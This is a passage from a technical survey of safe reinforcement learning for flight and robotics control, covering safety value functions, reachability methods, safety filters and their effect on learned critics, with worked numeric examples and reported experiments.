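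Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved the problem with a discounted safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

Here the discount factor γ is the probability that the run continues at each step. Otherwise, the run stops and the score is the current margin. For the aircraft with a constant margin of 5, the only solution is now V = 5. With γ = 0.9, a critic that starts at −20 moves to −17.5 on its first update, and every update removes a tenth of the remaining error. The update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the gap between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous size. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves the same property for a version with a worst-case disturbance at each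 step.

As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true safety value, but for any smaller γ it can have the wrong sign. For example, a policy might take an aircraft through margins of 5, 5, 2, −1 and 3 degrees, with the last value equal to its margin. Working backwards with γ = 0.9, the fourth value is −1, the third is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7, the second is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.13, and the first is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−0.13) ≈ 0.38. The first value is positive even though the margin later falls to −1.

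| Step | Margin | True safety value | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Discounted, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.38 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | −0.13 | −0.91 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −0.70 | −0.97 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With γ = 0.9, the first state has a positive value and counts as safe, although the aircraft exceeds its limit three steps later. When the motion has no randomness, any error makes a state look safer than it is, because the equation blends the current margin into the value, and the current margin is never smaller than the smallest margin on the path.

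A short formula shows how much warning the discounted value gives. If the aircraft has a constant margin m until it violates the limit by an amount d, the value n steps before the violation is

V = m − γⁿ(m + d)

This is negative only when γⁿ is greater than m/(m + d). For a margin of 5 degrees and a violation of 1 degree, the value turns negative 1 step before the violation with γ = 0.9, 18 steps before with γ = 0.99 and 182 steps before with γ = 0.999. At 50 steps a second, 18 steps is about a third of a second. The value turns negative earlier for a larger violation. With the same margin and γ = 0.99, it does so 109 steps before a 10-degree violation.

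Capping the margin also gives the designer more warning. If every margin above 1 degree counts as 1, the first state in the table has a value of −0.46 instead of 0.38, even with γ = 0.9. A cap of zero removes the wrong signs, because m is then zero and V is negative however far away the violation is. But all safe states also have a value of zero, so the critic no longer shows how much margin they have.

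### Keeping the boundary exact

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount in a way that leaves the sign alone. They state their equation for reaching a target and note that the version for avoiding a failure set is analogous. With one margin reading per step, that version is

V(s) = min{ g(s), γ max over actions of V(s′) }

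Multiplying a value by a positive number does not change its sign. For the path in the table, γ = 0.9 gives −0.73, −0.81, −0.9, −1 and 3, so every state that leads to the violation has a negative value. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction with a single solution, and that this solution has the same zero level as the undiscounted problem.

The size of the value is less informative. For an aircraft that keeps a margin of 5 forever, the equation becomes V = min{5, 0.9V}, and its only solution is zero. Over an unlimited horizon, every safe state has a value of exactly zero, just as when the designer caps the margin at zero. The later a violation occurs, the closer its effect on the value is to zero. In the experiments, the discount rate was 1 per second, so a violation 10 seconds away counts for 0.0045% of its depth. A neural network could easily make a larger error than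 that, which would blur the boundary the equation defines exactly between safe and unsafe states.

El-Hajj and colleagues tested the method on two small problems. In the first, a controller pushes an object along a line to a target. The learned values closely matched a grid solution, but the controller can reach the target from anywhere given unlimited time, so there was no boundary to check. In the second, a simple vehicle called the Dubins car has to avoid a circular region while moving at constant speed with a limited turning rate, much like an aircraft in level flight. The zero level of the learned value closely matched that of the undiscounted solution. The training targets came from a known model of the motion, and the researchers leave open whether learning with a neural network always converges.

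*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gets an exact boundary, but by summing a running cost along the path. It proves that the total is negative in exactly those states from which the system can reach the set in question. Because the total is a sum again, ordinary learning algorithms can handle it, but it no longer measures the smallest margin.

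*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the speed and stability of learning. In the equation of Fisac and colleagues, γ has to be below 1 for stability and close to 1 for accuracy, so improving one harms the other. Each update also carries information about a violation back only one step. Chen and colleagues instead choose a random number n, take n steps of recorded flight data, and use the smallest margin over those steps as the target. With a continuation probability of 0.99, n averages 100. For the first state in the table, the n steps include the violation with probability 0.99³, or 97%, in which case the target is immediately −1.

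After n steps, the algorithm includes the critic's estimate in the target with probability δⁿ. Any δ below 1 makes the update a contraction, and the designer can then improve accuracy by lengthening the horizon. Whenever the algorithm leaves out the estimate, however, the target misses any violation beyond step n. The researchers tested the method on simulated and real humanoid robots that had to keep their balance and avoid obstacles. It located the edge of the safe set and estimated margins more accurately than the one-step method. The researchers took the reference values from recordings of limited length, assuming that a robot that was safe at the end of a recording would stay safe.

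### Capping task value with safety value

A safety value alone cannot fly a mission, since the safest policy may do nothing useful. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine it with the reward in one joint value. Leaving out the disturbance, their equation is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, g(s) } + γ min{ r + E[V(s′)], Q_safe(s, a) }

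where V(s′) is the joint value of the best next action, and Q_safe is the safety value of the current policy after action a. The second minimum does most of the work. As long as the safety value is higher than the task value, the policy chooses actions by reward. Once it is lower, the safety value takes over, and an action that leads to a violation gets a negative score however much reward it offers.

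The two values have different units, so the designer multiplies the margin by a scale factor K. Suppose one safe action has a task value of 80 and a smallest margin of 6 degrees, another has a task value of 100 and a smallest margin of 5 degrees, and an unsafe third action has a task value of 120 and a smallest margin of −1 degree. With K = 50, the caps are 300, 250 and −50. Ignoring the small first term of the equation, the policy picks the action worth 100. With K = 10, the caps are 60, 50 and −10, and the policy picks the action worth 80. This choice is safe but gives up reward for unnecessary margin.

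Rao and colleagues prove that the cap costs no reward if K is at least

K* = (2 − γ)R_max / ((1 − γ)δ)

where R_max is the largest reward and δ is the smallest safety value that any of the safe policies under consideration has inside the viability kernel. With γ = 0.99, a largest reward of 1.2 and δ of half a degree, K* is 242 per degree. As δ shrinks to zero, K* grows without limit. For a continuous system, whose kernel reaches right up to states with no margin to spare, the designer can expect only that the loss of reward shrinks as K rises.

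The safety guarantee applies to problems small enough to store the values in a table. The algorithm updates the safety critic faster than the joint critic, so the safety estimate keeps up with the changing policy. Once the joint values are close enough to a safe set of values, further learning cannot make the policy unsafe, and the policy stays inside the kernel against every disturbance in the model. With a large enough K, it also converges to the best return that a safe policy can achieve. The proof does not show that training from an arbitrary start will get close enough for the guarantee to apply.

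It also assumes that every action that might leave the kernel has a clearly negative safety value, which is a demanding condition when violations are rare. The safety critic averages over random outcomes. If an action keeps a margin of 3 degrees 999 times in 1,000 and ends at −5 once, the average is 0.999 × 3 − 0.001 × 5 = 2.99, which looks safe. The aggressive climb, with its 1-in-1,000 chance of a stall, would break the assumption this way. An action whose violation lies many steps ahead could also break it, because the safety critic uses the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues.

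For larger problems, Rao and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks and called the algorithm JointSAC. They tested it on 11 simulated tasks, mostly walking and running robots, while a second network learned to disturb the robot as harmfully as it could. They trained five policies per task and ran each 300 times. The average cost was 0.00 on seven tasks, and the highest was 0.03. These are the average return and cost on four of the tasks:

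| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 3,267; 0.03 | 1,170; 0.00 | 1,074; 0.97 | 755; 0.40 |
| Two-legged walker | 2,870; 0.00 | 973; 0.00 | 3,963; 0.25 | 701; 0.27 |
| Half-cheetah with speed limit | 1,783; 0.00 | 986; 0.01 | 2,214; 152.87 | 2,256; 0.15 |
| Walker with speed limit | 1,842; 0.01 | 547; 0.35 | 1,583; 1.56 | 462; 0.76 |

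The Lagrangian methods sometimes had higher returns, but with more violations. The safety filter, which overrode a separately trained policy near the boundary, also had very low costs on most tasks, and JointSAC's main advantage over it was a much higher return. The half-cheetah figure of 152.87 has a standard deviation of 341 across five training runs, so it probably reflects one very bad run.

Rao and colleagues state that the strict guarantee no longer holds with neural networks. They also report that a very large K can make training numerically unstable, so designers have to find the largest K that keeps training stable by trial and error.

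### A separate price for each state

The Lagrangian methods in the previous section use one multiplier for the average cost over all starting states. Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, a 2022 method that Ganai and colleagues review, applies the constraint to each state and uses a network to set a separate multiplier λ(s). Let W(s) be the worst violation on the path from s, or zero if there is none. The method looks for

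min over policies, max over λ(s) ≥ 0, of E[ V_R(s) × (−1) + λ(s)W(s) ]

If some policy can keep a state safe, W(s) can reach zero and the multiplier settles at a finite value. The policy then maximises the return. If no policy can keep the state safe, W(s) stays positive and the multiplier keeps growing until the reward no longer matters, so the policy minimises the worst violation instead. For an aircraft that starts in heavy icing, the controller would limit the depth of the stall, and the violation would not count against any allowance for flights in clear air.

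The algorithm has to learn which states belong to the kernel while the policy is still changing. Its convergence proof requires the critics to update fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. Because the multipliers change slowly, they reflect what earlier policies achieved. If an earlier policy kept a state safe and a later one does not, the multiplier rises and penalises the later policy. The proof guarantees only a locally optimal policy and assumes deterministic dynamics.

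With random motion, the expected worst violation is of little use, because almost every state has some chance of a violation. Ganai and colleagues describe a replacement, the reachability estimation function φ(s), which is the lowest probability of ever violating the constraint that any policy can achieve from s. It obeys

φ(s) = max{ c(s), min over actions of E[φ(s′)] }

where c(s) is 1 in a violating state and 0 elsewhere. The method built on it, RESPO, weights the reward objective by the probability of staying safe. Outside the kernel it minimises the cumulative cost, which gives the controller a reason to bring the aircraft back inside its limits. To learn φ, however, RESPO multiplies the future term by γ. For a fixed policy, φ then equals the discounted failure value, which understates the risk of late violations.

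### Expanding the safe region step by step

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm whose safe region, unlike that of a Lagrangian method, never shrinks from one policy to the next. It repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the return of the current policy from each state.
2. Find the region in which the current policy stays safe forever.
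3. Inside that region, choose the actions with the highest return among those that do not leave it. Outside, choose the actions that bring the policy closest to safety.

They identify the region with a feasibility function, F(s) = γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. If no violation occurs, F is zero. The first state in the earlier example is three steps from a violation, so with γ = 0.9 its F is 0.73. F depends on when a violation will occur but not on how large it will be.

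The region can only grow because of the third step. States already in the region remain in it because the new policy may not choose an action that leaves it, and states outside can join if the new policy avoids a violation from there. Yang and colleagues prove that the region expands to the whole viability kernel and that the return inside it never falls. After k rounds, the error in F is at most γᵏ times its initial size. The proof covers deterministic systems with finitely many states and assumes exact calculations.

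A neural network's estimate of F is never exactly zero, so the researchers counted a state as safe when F was below 0.1. For γ = 0.99, this threshold accepts any state whose next violation is at least 230 steps away, or 4.6 seconds at 50 steps a second. The threshold is sound only if an aircraft that can avoid a violation for 4.6 seconds can avoid it forever. This assumption is plausible for an angle-of-attack limit but doubtful for terrain or fuel.

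Feasible policy iteration was compared with four other algorithms on four control tasks: following another car, keeping in a lane, swinging up a pendulum, and flying a simulated quadrotor around a vertical circle within height limits. Test runs started from an evenly spaced grid of states. Feasible policy iteration had no violations on any task, while each of the other algorithms had violations on at least one. CPO broke the limit in every lane-keeping run, and SAC-Lagrangian broke it in 8.9% of quadrotor runs. On four Safety Gym navigation tasks with many more state variables, feasible policy iteration's violations during training fell close to zero but did not disappear.

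### Turning the task into a budget

So and Fan published another way to avoid multipliers in 2023, which Ganai and colleagues also describe. It minimises a total task cost, such as the accumulated distance from a target height, under the condition that the aircraft never enters the failure set. The method rewrites this as a search for the smallest budget z for which some policy satisfies

max{ worst violation, total task cost − z } ≤ 0

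Here a negative "worst violation" means the aircraft kept a positive margin throughout. Mathematicians call this formulation the epigraph form. Because it takes the maximum of the two terms rather than their sum, a lower task cost cannot offset a violation.

The algorithm first trains a policy and a value function that take the state and the remaining budget z as inputs, deducting the task cost from z at each step. It then trains a second network to supply the smallest workable z for each state. *Saute RL* also puts a budget in the state, but to limit violations rather than task cost.

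If the second network's estimate of z is too low, the controller can be unsafe even when the value function is exact. For example, a steep path might have a task cost of 20 and exceed a limit by 1 degree, while a gentle path has a task cost of 30 and keeps a margin of 2 degrees. With z = 30, the maximum is 1 for the steep path and 0 for the gentle one, so the policy chooses the gentle path. With z = 25, the maximum is 1 for the steep path and 5 for the gentle one, so the policy chooses the steep path and breaks the limit.

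So and Fan applied the method to a simulated F-16 fighter with 17 state variables, far more than the grid method's six. The aircraft had to avoid hitting the ground while it settled into a low-altitude corridor. This is one of the few reachability results for a full aircraft model. The simulation had no gusts or other disturbances, so it does not show how much margin the policy would keep in rough air.

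### Budgeting time outside the normal envelope

A landing adds the requirement to arrive somewhere. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats such problems with a second margin, l, which is positive inside the target set. Without discounting, the value is

V(s) = min{ g(s), max{ l(s), max over actions of V(s′) } }

The value is zero or more when the aircraft can reach the target without entering the failure set on the way. Discounting treats a run as if it might stop early, and a run that stops early has not reached the target. For any γ below 1, the equation therefore errs on the side of caution and counts too few states as recoverable, whereas the equation for avoidance alone counts too many.

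In an emergency, even the exact set can be too small. After an engine failure, an aircraft might be able to reach a runway only by flying for a few seconds below its normal minimum speed. Soft-constrained reachability allows this by treating the normal envelope as a limit with a time budget, while the outer limits, such as the stall and the ground, remain absolute. The remaining budget b becomes part of the state. It falls by the length of the time step whenever the aircraft is outside the normal envelope and otherwise stays the same. The margin is then

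g = min{ g_outer(s), b }

so the aircraft fails if it crosses an outer limit or overspends its time.

Suppose that reaching the nearest runway takes at least 3 seconds outside the envelope. The value is non-negative with a budget of 5 seconds, so the controller can attempt the landing, but it is negative with a budget of 2 seconds. The smallest budget that makes the value non-negative is the minimum time outside the envelope that the landing requires, and a controller can use it to compare runways. A runway that requires no such time is a better choice than one that requires 3 seconds, provided both are long enough.

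A time budget doesn't limit the depth of a violation, but the designer can instead budget depth multiplied by time. Either budget adds a state variable, so a grid with 50 budget levels makes the calculation 50 times larger.

### Margins, dimensions and missing guarantees

All of these methods need a way to measure violations, and those that record how deep a violation goes need a continuous margin for every limit. Angle of attack and height have obvious margins, but structural damage and an unrecoverable spin do not. When an aircraft has several limits, the designer usually takes the smallest of their margins, which means comparing degrees with metres. Rescaling one margin changes which limit dominates the size of the safety value. It does not change the sign of the true value, but it can change the sign under the discounted equation. Rao and colleagues add that their method assumes the controller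 can observe the full state, although an aircraft has to estimate quantities such as sideslip or ice on the wing from its sensors.

Learning has extended reachability from six variables to more than 100 in some robot tasks, where most of the inputs are distance readings from a laser scanner, but learned solutions lack the assurance of a grid solution. The contraction proofs show that exact updates converge, whereas a neural network makes approximate updates from a limited set of flights. Ganai and colleagues note that the network can also forget what it learned about states that are no longer visited. El-Hajj and colleagues could compare their learned boundary with a reference solution because the Dubins car has only three state variables. No such reference is available for an F-16 with 17 variables, because a grid of even 10 points per variable would need 10¹⁷ points.

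## Blocking unsafe actions and what this does to the learned values

The methods described so far change which commands the policy learns to output, but the aircraft still carries out every command it receives. A safety filter sits between the policy and the controls and replaces any unsafe command before it reaches them. A good filter can prevent violations starting with the first training flight, but it also changes the data that the critic learns from.

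### Masks, barriers and backup controllers

When the policy picks from a short list of actions, the simplest filter is a mask, which removes the unsafe actions in each state. Engineers also call this a shield, particularly when they derive it from a simplified model with finitely many states. A mask that checks only the next step can let the aircraft reach a state with no safe actions left, so the designer should compute the mask with the trimming procedure that finds a viability kernel.

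With continuous commands, the filter can instead change the command as little as possible. A control barrier function h(s) is positive inside the set of states that the filter protects and zero on its edge. The filter accepts a command u only if

ḣ(s, u) ≥ −αh(s)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command and α is a positive constant. Otherwise it executes the nearest command that satisfies the inequality. Suppose h is 15 degrees minus the angle of attack, α is 2 per second, and the command sets how fast the angle changes. At 10 degrees the angle may rise by up to 10 degrees per second, at 14 degrees by 2, and at 15 degrees not at all. If the policy asks for 6 degrees per second at 14 degrees, the filter executes 2. The margin then shrinks no faster than an exponential decay, which never reaches zero.

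This works only if some available command satisfies the inequality in every protected state. For a diving aircraft, height minus the height lost in a pull-out meets this condition, and this is the safety value from the earlier dive example. Height above the ground alone does not meet it, because the controls cannot change the rate of descent instantly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions to the VISTA F-16, a full-size research jet.

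Aerospace engineers use the term run-time assurance for any system that monitors a main controller and intervenes to keep the vehicle safe. In the simplex form, the monitor predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to. If that state is safe, the command goes through; otherwise, a simpler backup controller takes over. An explicit monitor checks whether the predicted state is in a safe set that engineers worked out beforehand. An implicit monitor simulates the backup controller from the predicted state and checks that the aircraft stays within limits.

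The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) for fighter aircraft is an implicit simplex design, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The pilot is the main controller, and the backup rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) adds that the system contains no machine learning and acts only after a pilot would have pulled up, so it rarely disturbs a mission. The aircraft in the earlier dive example needs 149 metres to pull out, so a filter of this kind would let it descend almost to that height before taking over.

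### What the critic learns behind a filter

Suppose that all the stalls in the climbing example come from one command, a sharp pull on the elevator, which the aggressive policy issues on one step in 1,000. A filter recognises the sharp pull and replaces it with the cautious command, which earns 1.0. The aircraft never stalls, and the value becomes

V = (0.999 × 1.2 + 0.001 × 1.0) / 0.01 = 119.98.

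Without the filter, the policy's value is 109.2. A critic trained with the filter active learns a value of 119.98, which is correct for the policy and filter together but too high for the policy alone.

The error is far larger for the sharp pull. With the filter, the critic assigns it a Q of 1.0 + 0.99 × 119.98 = 119.78, only 0.2 below that of an ordinary aggressive command. Without the filter, the pull earns 1.2 but stalls the aircraft and ends the flight, so its Q is 1.2.

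A difference of 0.2 provides only a weak training signal against the sharp pull. If the policy ends up commanding that pull on a tenth of steps, its value with the filter falls only to 118. Without the filter, the aircraft stalls after 10 steps on average and the value drops to 11.

A cost critic gives no better warning of unsafe actions. Because the filter prevents violations during training, the critic learns a cost of zero everywhere, and the multiplier in a Lagrangian method falls to zero. The designer can avoid this by counting the filter's corrections as costs.

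Changing the filter also makes the learned values wrong, even if the new filter is just as safe. Suppose the new filter responds to each sharp pull with a 20-step recovery that earns no reward. The policy that pulls on a tenth of steps is then worth about 40 instead of 118. The aircraft still never stalls, but the cautious climb, worth 100, would be the better choice.

### Several proposals, one executed action

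*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effects of action aliasing, where a filter maps many proposed actions to the same command. In the barrier example, the filter limits an aircraft at 14 degrees to a rise of 2 degrees per second whether the policy requests 3, 6 or 20. All three requests lead to the same next state and reward, so they have the same Q-value.

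This matters if the best command is gentler, such as 1 degree per second. Q has no slope between 3 and 20, so an algorithm that improves the policy by following the slope of Q will not move a policy that outputs 6 toward a lower command. Markgraf and colleagues call this a "flat-lining critic". In their simulated quadrotor task, the proposed action is still outside the safe set after 50 policy updates, and the corrected action is not the best safe one. The problem may be smaller with an inaccurate critic, because its errors can leave some slope where the true Q is flat.

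The designer can instead treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and calculate how the executed action changes with the proposed one. The critic then evaluates only executed actions, but the problem remains because a small change to a proposed action beyond the limit doesn't change the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same optimal values. In their experiments, this aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, although suitable remedies closed the gap.

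The usual remedy is to subtract a correction penalty from the reward:

penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With w = 1, requests for 3, 6 and 20 degrees per second incur penalties of 1, 16 and 324, so Q rises again as the request gets closer to the limit. A fixed penalty for every correction would leave Q flat between 3 and 20 degrees per second. If a separate critic learns the expected future penalties, just as a cost critic learns expected future violations, the designer can see where the policy relies on the filter.

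### Four ways to combine learning and filtering

The designer has to decide when the filter operates and which action the learning algorithm records.

| Choice | What the critic estimates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only in service | Return of the policy alone | Violations in training, and a policy unprepared for corrections |
| Filter in training, record the proposed action | Return of policy and filter together | Unsafe proposals can look harmless |
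| Filter in training, record the executed action | Return of actions the filter allows | No data on unsafe proposals |
| Filter in training, record the proposed action and penalise corrections | Joint return minus future penalties | The penalty weight needs tuning |

The third choice also depends on the algorithm. On-policy methods such as PPO learn from actions that the current policy chose. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), these methods must therefore record the action the policy proposed. Off-policy methods such as soft actor-critic (SAC) can learn from actions from other sources, and can treat the filter's command as an expert's example.

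### Drones that train with a filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested these choices on a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. The drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly outside the permitted area, so perfect tracking would have broken the limits. The filter planned 20 steps ahead, at 50 steps a second, and searched for the smallest correction that still left a safe path. The researchers trained PPO policies with five random seeds per setting and tested them from 100 safe starting states. The maximum return was 250.

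The "filtered" policies in the table were trained with three changes: the filter corrected their actions, they received a penalty for each correction, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe path.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Unfiltered, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
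| Filtered, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filtered, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The policy that earned the highest return with the filter on lost 85% of that return when the researchers removed the filter. A correction penalty with a weight of 10 eliminated the average loss, but the return without the filter had a standard deviation of 50, so some flights still went badly. In testing, no policy broke a limit with the filter on, but every kind of policy did with it off, so the filter was still needed even with a large correction penalty.

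Filtering's clearest benefit was that it almost eliminated violations during training. The few that remained occurred because the filter treated the limits as slightly soft so that it could always find a solution. Filtering raised the final return only slightly, to 214.1 from 210.3 for the best unfiltered policy, with standard deviations of about 14. Policies trained without the filter tended to chatter, repeatedly pushing against a limit while the filter corrected them. Filtering and safe starting states let the drone reach 80% of its final return ten times faster, although each training step took about five times as long with all three changes.

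Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew a real Crazyflie five times with each of several policies. The filtered policy with a weight of 1 scored 316.1 out of a possible 375. Policies trained without the filter scored 263.5 with no penalty and 311.7 with a violation penalty of 1, so an ordinary penalty produced most of the improvement.

### The Air Force Research Laboratory ablations

An ablation study removes or changes one part of a method at a time to find out what each part contributes. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory and partner institutions trained 880 policies for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They used two algorithms (PPO and SAC), four filter designs and five training arrangements, with ten random seeds for each combination. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft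 in two or three dimensions.

In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The speed limit tightens as the spacecraft gets closer, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres away. These are the PPO results for two-dimensional docking with an explicit simplex filter:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter | Violating steps per run without filter |
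|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| Unfiltered, violations penalised | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filtered | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filtered, corrections penalised | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filtered, executed action recorded | 0% | 0% | 18 |

Success rates alone don't show how much a policy depends on the filter. The policy trained with the filter but no penalty still docked 83% of the time without it, but broke the speed limit on 155 of an average 230 steps. Penalising the filter's corrections cut this to about one step. The runs in the last row were in violation at every step, and they look fairly safe only because they ended after an average of 18 steps.

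Recording the executed action also hurt PPO on the pendulum, where the average return fell from 851 with the filter to 307 without it. PPO's updates assume that the policy chose the recorded action, which is false when the filter has corrected it. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the corrections also kept the policy from exploring near the limits. SAC, trained the same way on the pendulum, scored about 985 with or without the filter.

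How much the policies depended on the filter varied with the type of filter and the random seed. With an implicit simplex filter and no penalty, success at two-dimensional docking fell from 92% to 34% when the researchers removed the filter. With a penalty, it fell from 73% to 46%. In three-dimensional docking with the same penalty, success was about 90% with or without the filter. Across all the experiments, explicit simplex filters produced the most reliable policies. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to these filters intervening late, which lets the policy collect more varied data than it would with a filter that corrects it gradually.

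The study judged policies mainly by how well they performed without the filter. On that measure, unfiltered training with a penalty for violations was the most consistent choice. Filtered training with a penalty for corrections came second, and the study recommends it when training itself has to be safe. SAC almost never docked in any configuration with the explicit simplex filter, so those runs provide little evidence about the effect of filters.

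### When a filter need not cost performance

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2026), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues proved that a safety filter need not limit how well a policy can do its task, although many researchers have assumed that it does. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. An action counts as safe only if every possible outcome keeps the system in the viability kernel.

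A perfect filter never changes a safe action, so every safe policy remains available behind it and earns the same return as before. The filter also replaces every unsafe action, so only safe policies are available. The best return behind the filter must therefore equal the best return of any safe policy. If a learning algorithm comes within some small amount of the best filtered return, the policy and filter together come within the same amount of the best safe return.

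The theorem requires that every episode start inside the kernel, that rewards be bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter not change over time. The same filter must also be used in deployment. The result applies only to the policy and filter together, so the policy that performs best with the filter may still constantly propose unsafe actions. The theorem also does not address learning speed, so action aliasing can still slow training even though the best return is unchanged.

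A filter that blocks too much reduces performance. If the wing is safe up to 12 degrees but the filter stops the aircraft at 10, the policy can never use the steeper climbs in between. A perfect filter also allows no risk, so in the original climbing example, where any aggressive step can cause a stall, it blocks every aggressive step and the best return is 100. If gusts make every climb slightly risky, the kernel is empty and the theorem does not apply.

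Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two Safety Gymnasium tasks. In one, a simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. They used SAC with two approximate filters, both based on a learned safety value function and a learned fallback policy. The first used the learned value to check whether an action was safe. The second simulated the action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car reached a known safe condition within a fixed time.

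The simulating filter had no violations in either task over five random seeds. The value-based filter had some because its network made errors, but it had fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC. On the goal task, both filtered policies matched the return of unfiltered SAC. On the circle task, the simulating filter led to a higher return, probably because it kept crashes from wasting training time.

Unlike a fixed-wing aircraft, the car can stop and stay safe indefinitely. An aircraft filter would need some other safe end condition, such as a steady climb away from terrain, and a simulation accurate enough to show that the aircraft will reach it.

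### Building safety into the available actions

If every action on the list is safe, the policy needs no correction. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated vehicle cruising at 2,500 metres per second. The policy chooses among 20 combinations of angle of attack and throttle. Hard limits apply to air pressure from the vehicle's motion, structural load, heating and Mach number. The method divides altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass into about 10,000 cells and, before training, uses the trimming procedure to find the permitted actions in each.

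The mask must apply to the learning rule as well as the policy. In the Bellman update, Rastgoftar takes the maximum of Q only over permitted actions. Otherwise, blocked actions could distort the values, because the vehicle never tries them and their entries keep their initial values. If the table starts at zero and most rewards are negative, as they are here, the blocked actions would soon have the highest values. Removing the mask during operation would then make the policy choose the actions it was meant to avoid.

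The safety check covers only one representative state per cell. In the dive example, a cell from 100 to 200 metres would pass because its midpoint, 150 metres, is just high enough for a pull-out, but an aircraft at 110 metres would crash. The evidence is also thin, since Rastgoftar presents only one simulated flight, in which the aircraft started with its flight-path angle outside the normal range and recovered without breaking a hard limit.

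Two papers on quadrotors go further by making each action a complete feedback controller. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, April 2026), a policy switches among controllers that are each stable on their own. A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. None of the 40 simulated flights per policy ended unsafely, even when the program picked controllers at random. Random switching had a lower average return, at −2,353 against −1,873 for the learned policy.

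Stability of each controller does not guarantee stability when a policy switches between them, because each may reduce a different measure of error while increasing another's. The April design required the policy to hold each choice for a minimum time. In September, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, replaced this with a single measure for all 81 controllers:

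V(z) = zᵀPz

Here z lists the tracking errors and P is a fixed matrix. V is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that a stable controller reduces, not a value function. The designers check that every controller reduces V at the edge of a chosen set, V ≤ ρ, that lies within the error limits, so no sequence of controller choices can take the drone out of the set. The reward therefore needs no safety penalty, and the learned Q-values reflect only tracking, effort and smoothness.

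In simulation, the learned policy had a hovering error of 10.9 millimetres, compared with 13.3 millimetres for one fixed controller from the same library. The researchers also trained a policy on a second library of 81 controllers that were individually stable but failed the common test. Both policies were safe under ideal conditions. With a sensor delay of 60 milliseconds, the policy using the certified library stayed safe in all 200 flights, while the policy using the second library stayed safe in only 2%. The second library also had a wider range of controller settings, so the missing certificate may not have caused the failures.

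The proof assumes an exact model, no delay and motors that never reach their limits, and covers only tracking errors. Every policy failed with a delay of 100 milliseconds, including those restricted to certified controllers.

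## Checking that a learned value function reports violations correctly

A trained critic only approximates the exact value functions that the earlier proofs assume, so it can predict a low cost when the aircraft is about to stall. The designer has to compare the critic's predictions with what happens in simulated flight and, where possible, with an exact solution before relying on it.

### Where the errors come from

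The simplest cause is missing data. In the climbing example, the correct discounted failure value of the aggressive climb is 0.090. On data without a stall, each full update multiplies the critic's estimate by 0.99, so 100 updates reduce it from 0.090 to 0.033. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) reports a similar effect in robot navigation tasks where costs are rare. Early in training, the critics predicted too little cost and the policies exceeded their limits. A designer can suspect missing data when the predicted cost is close to zero and jumps whenever a failure enters the data.

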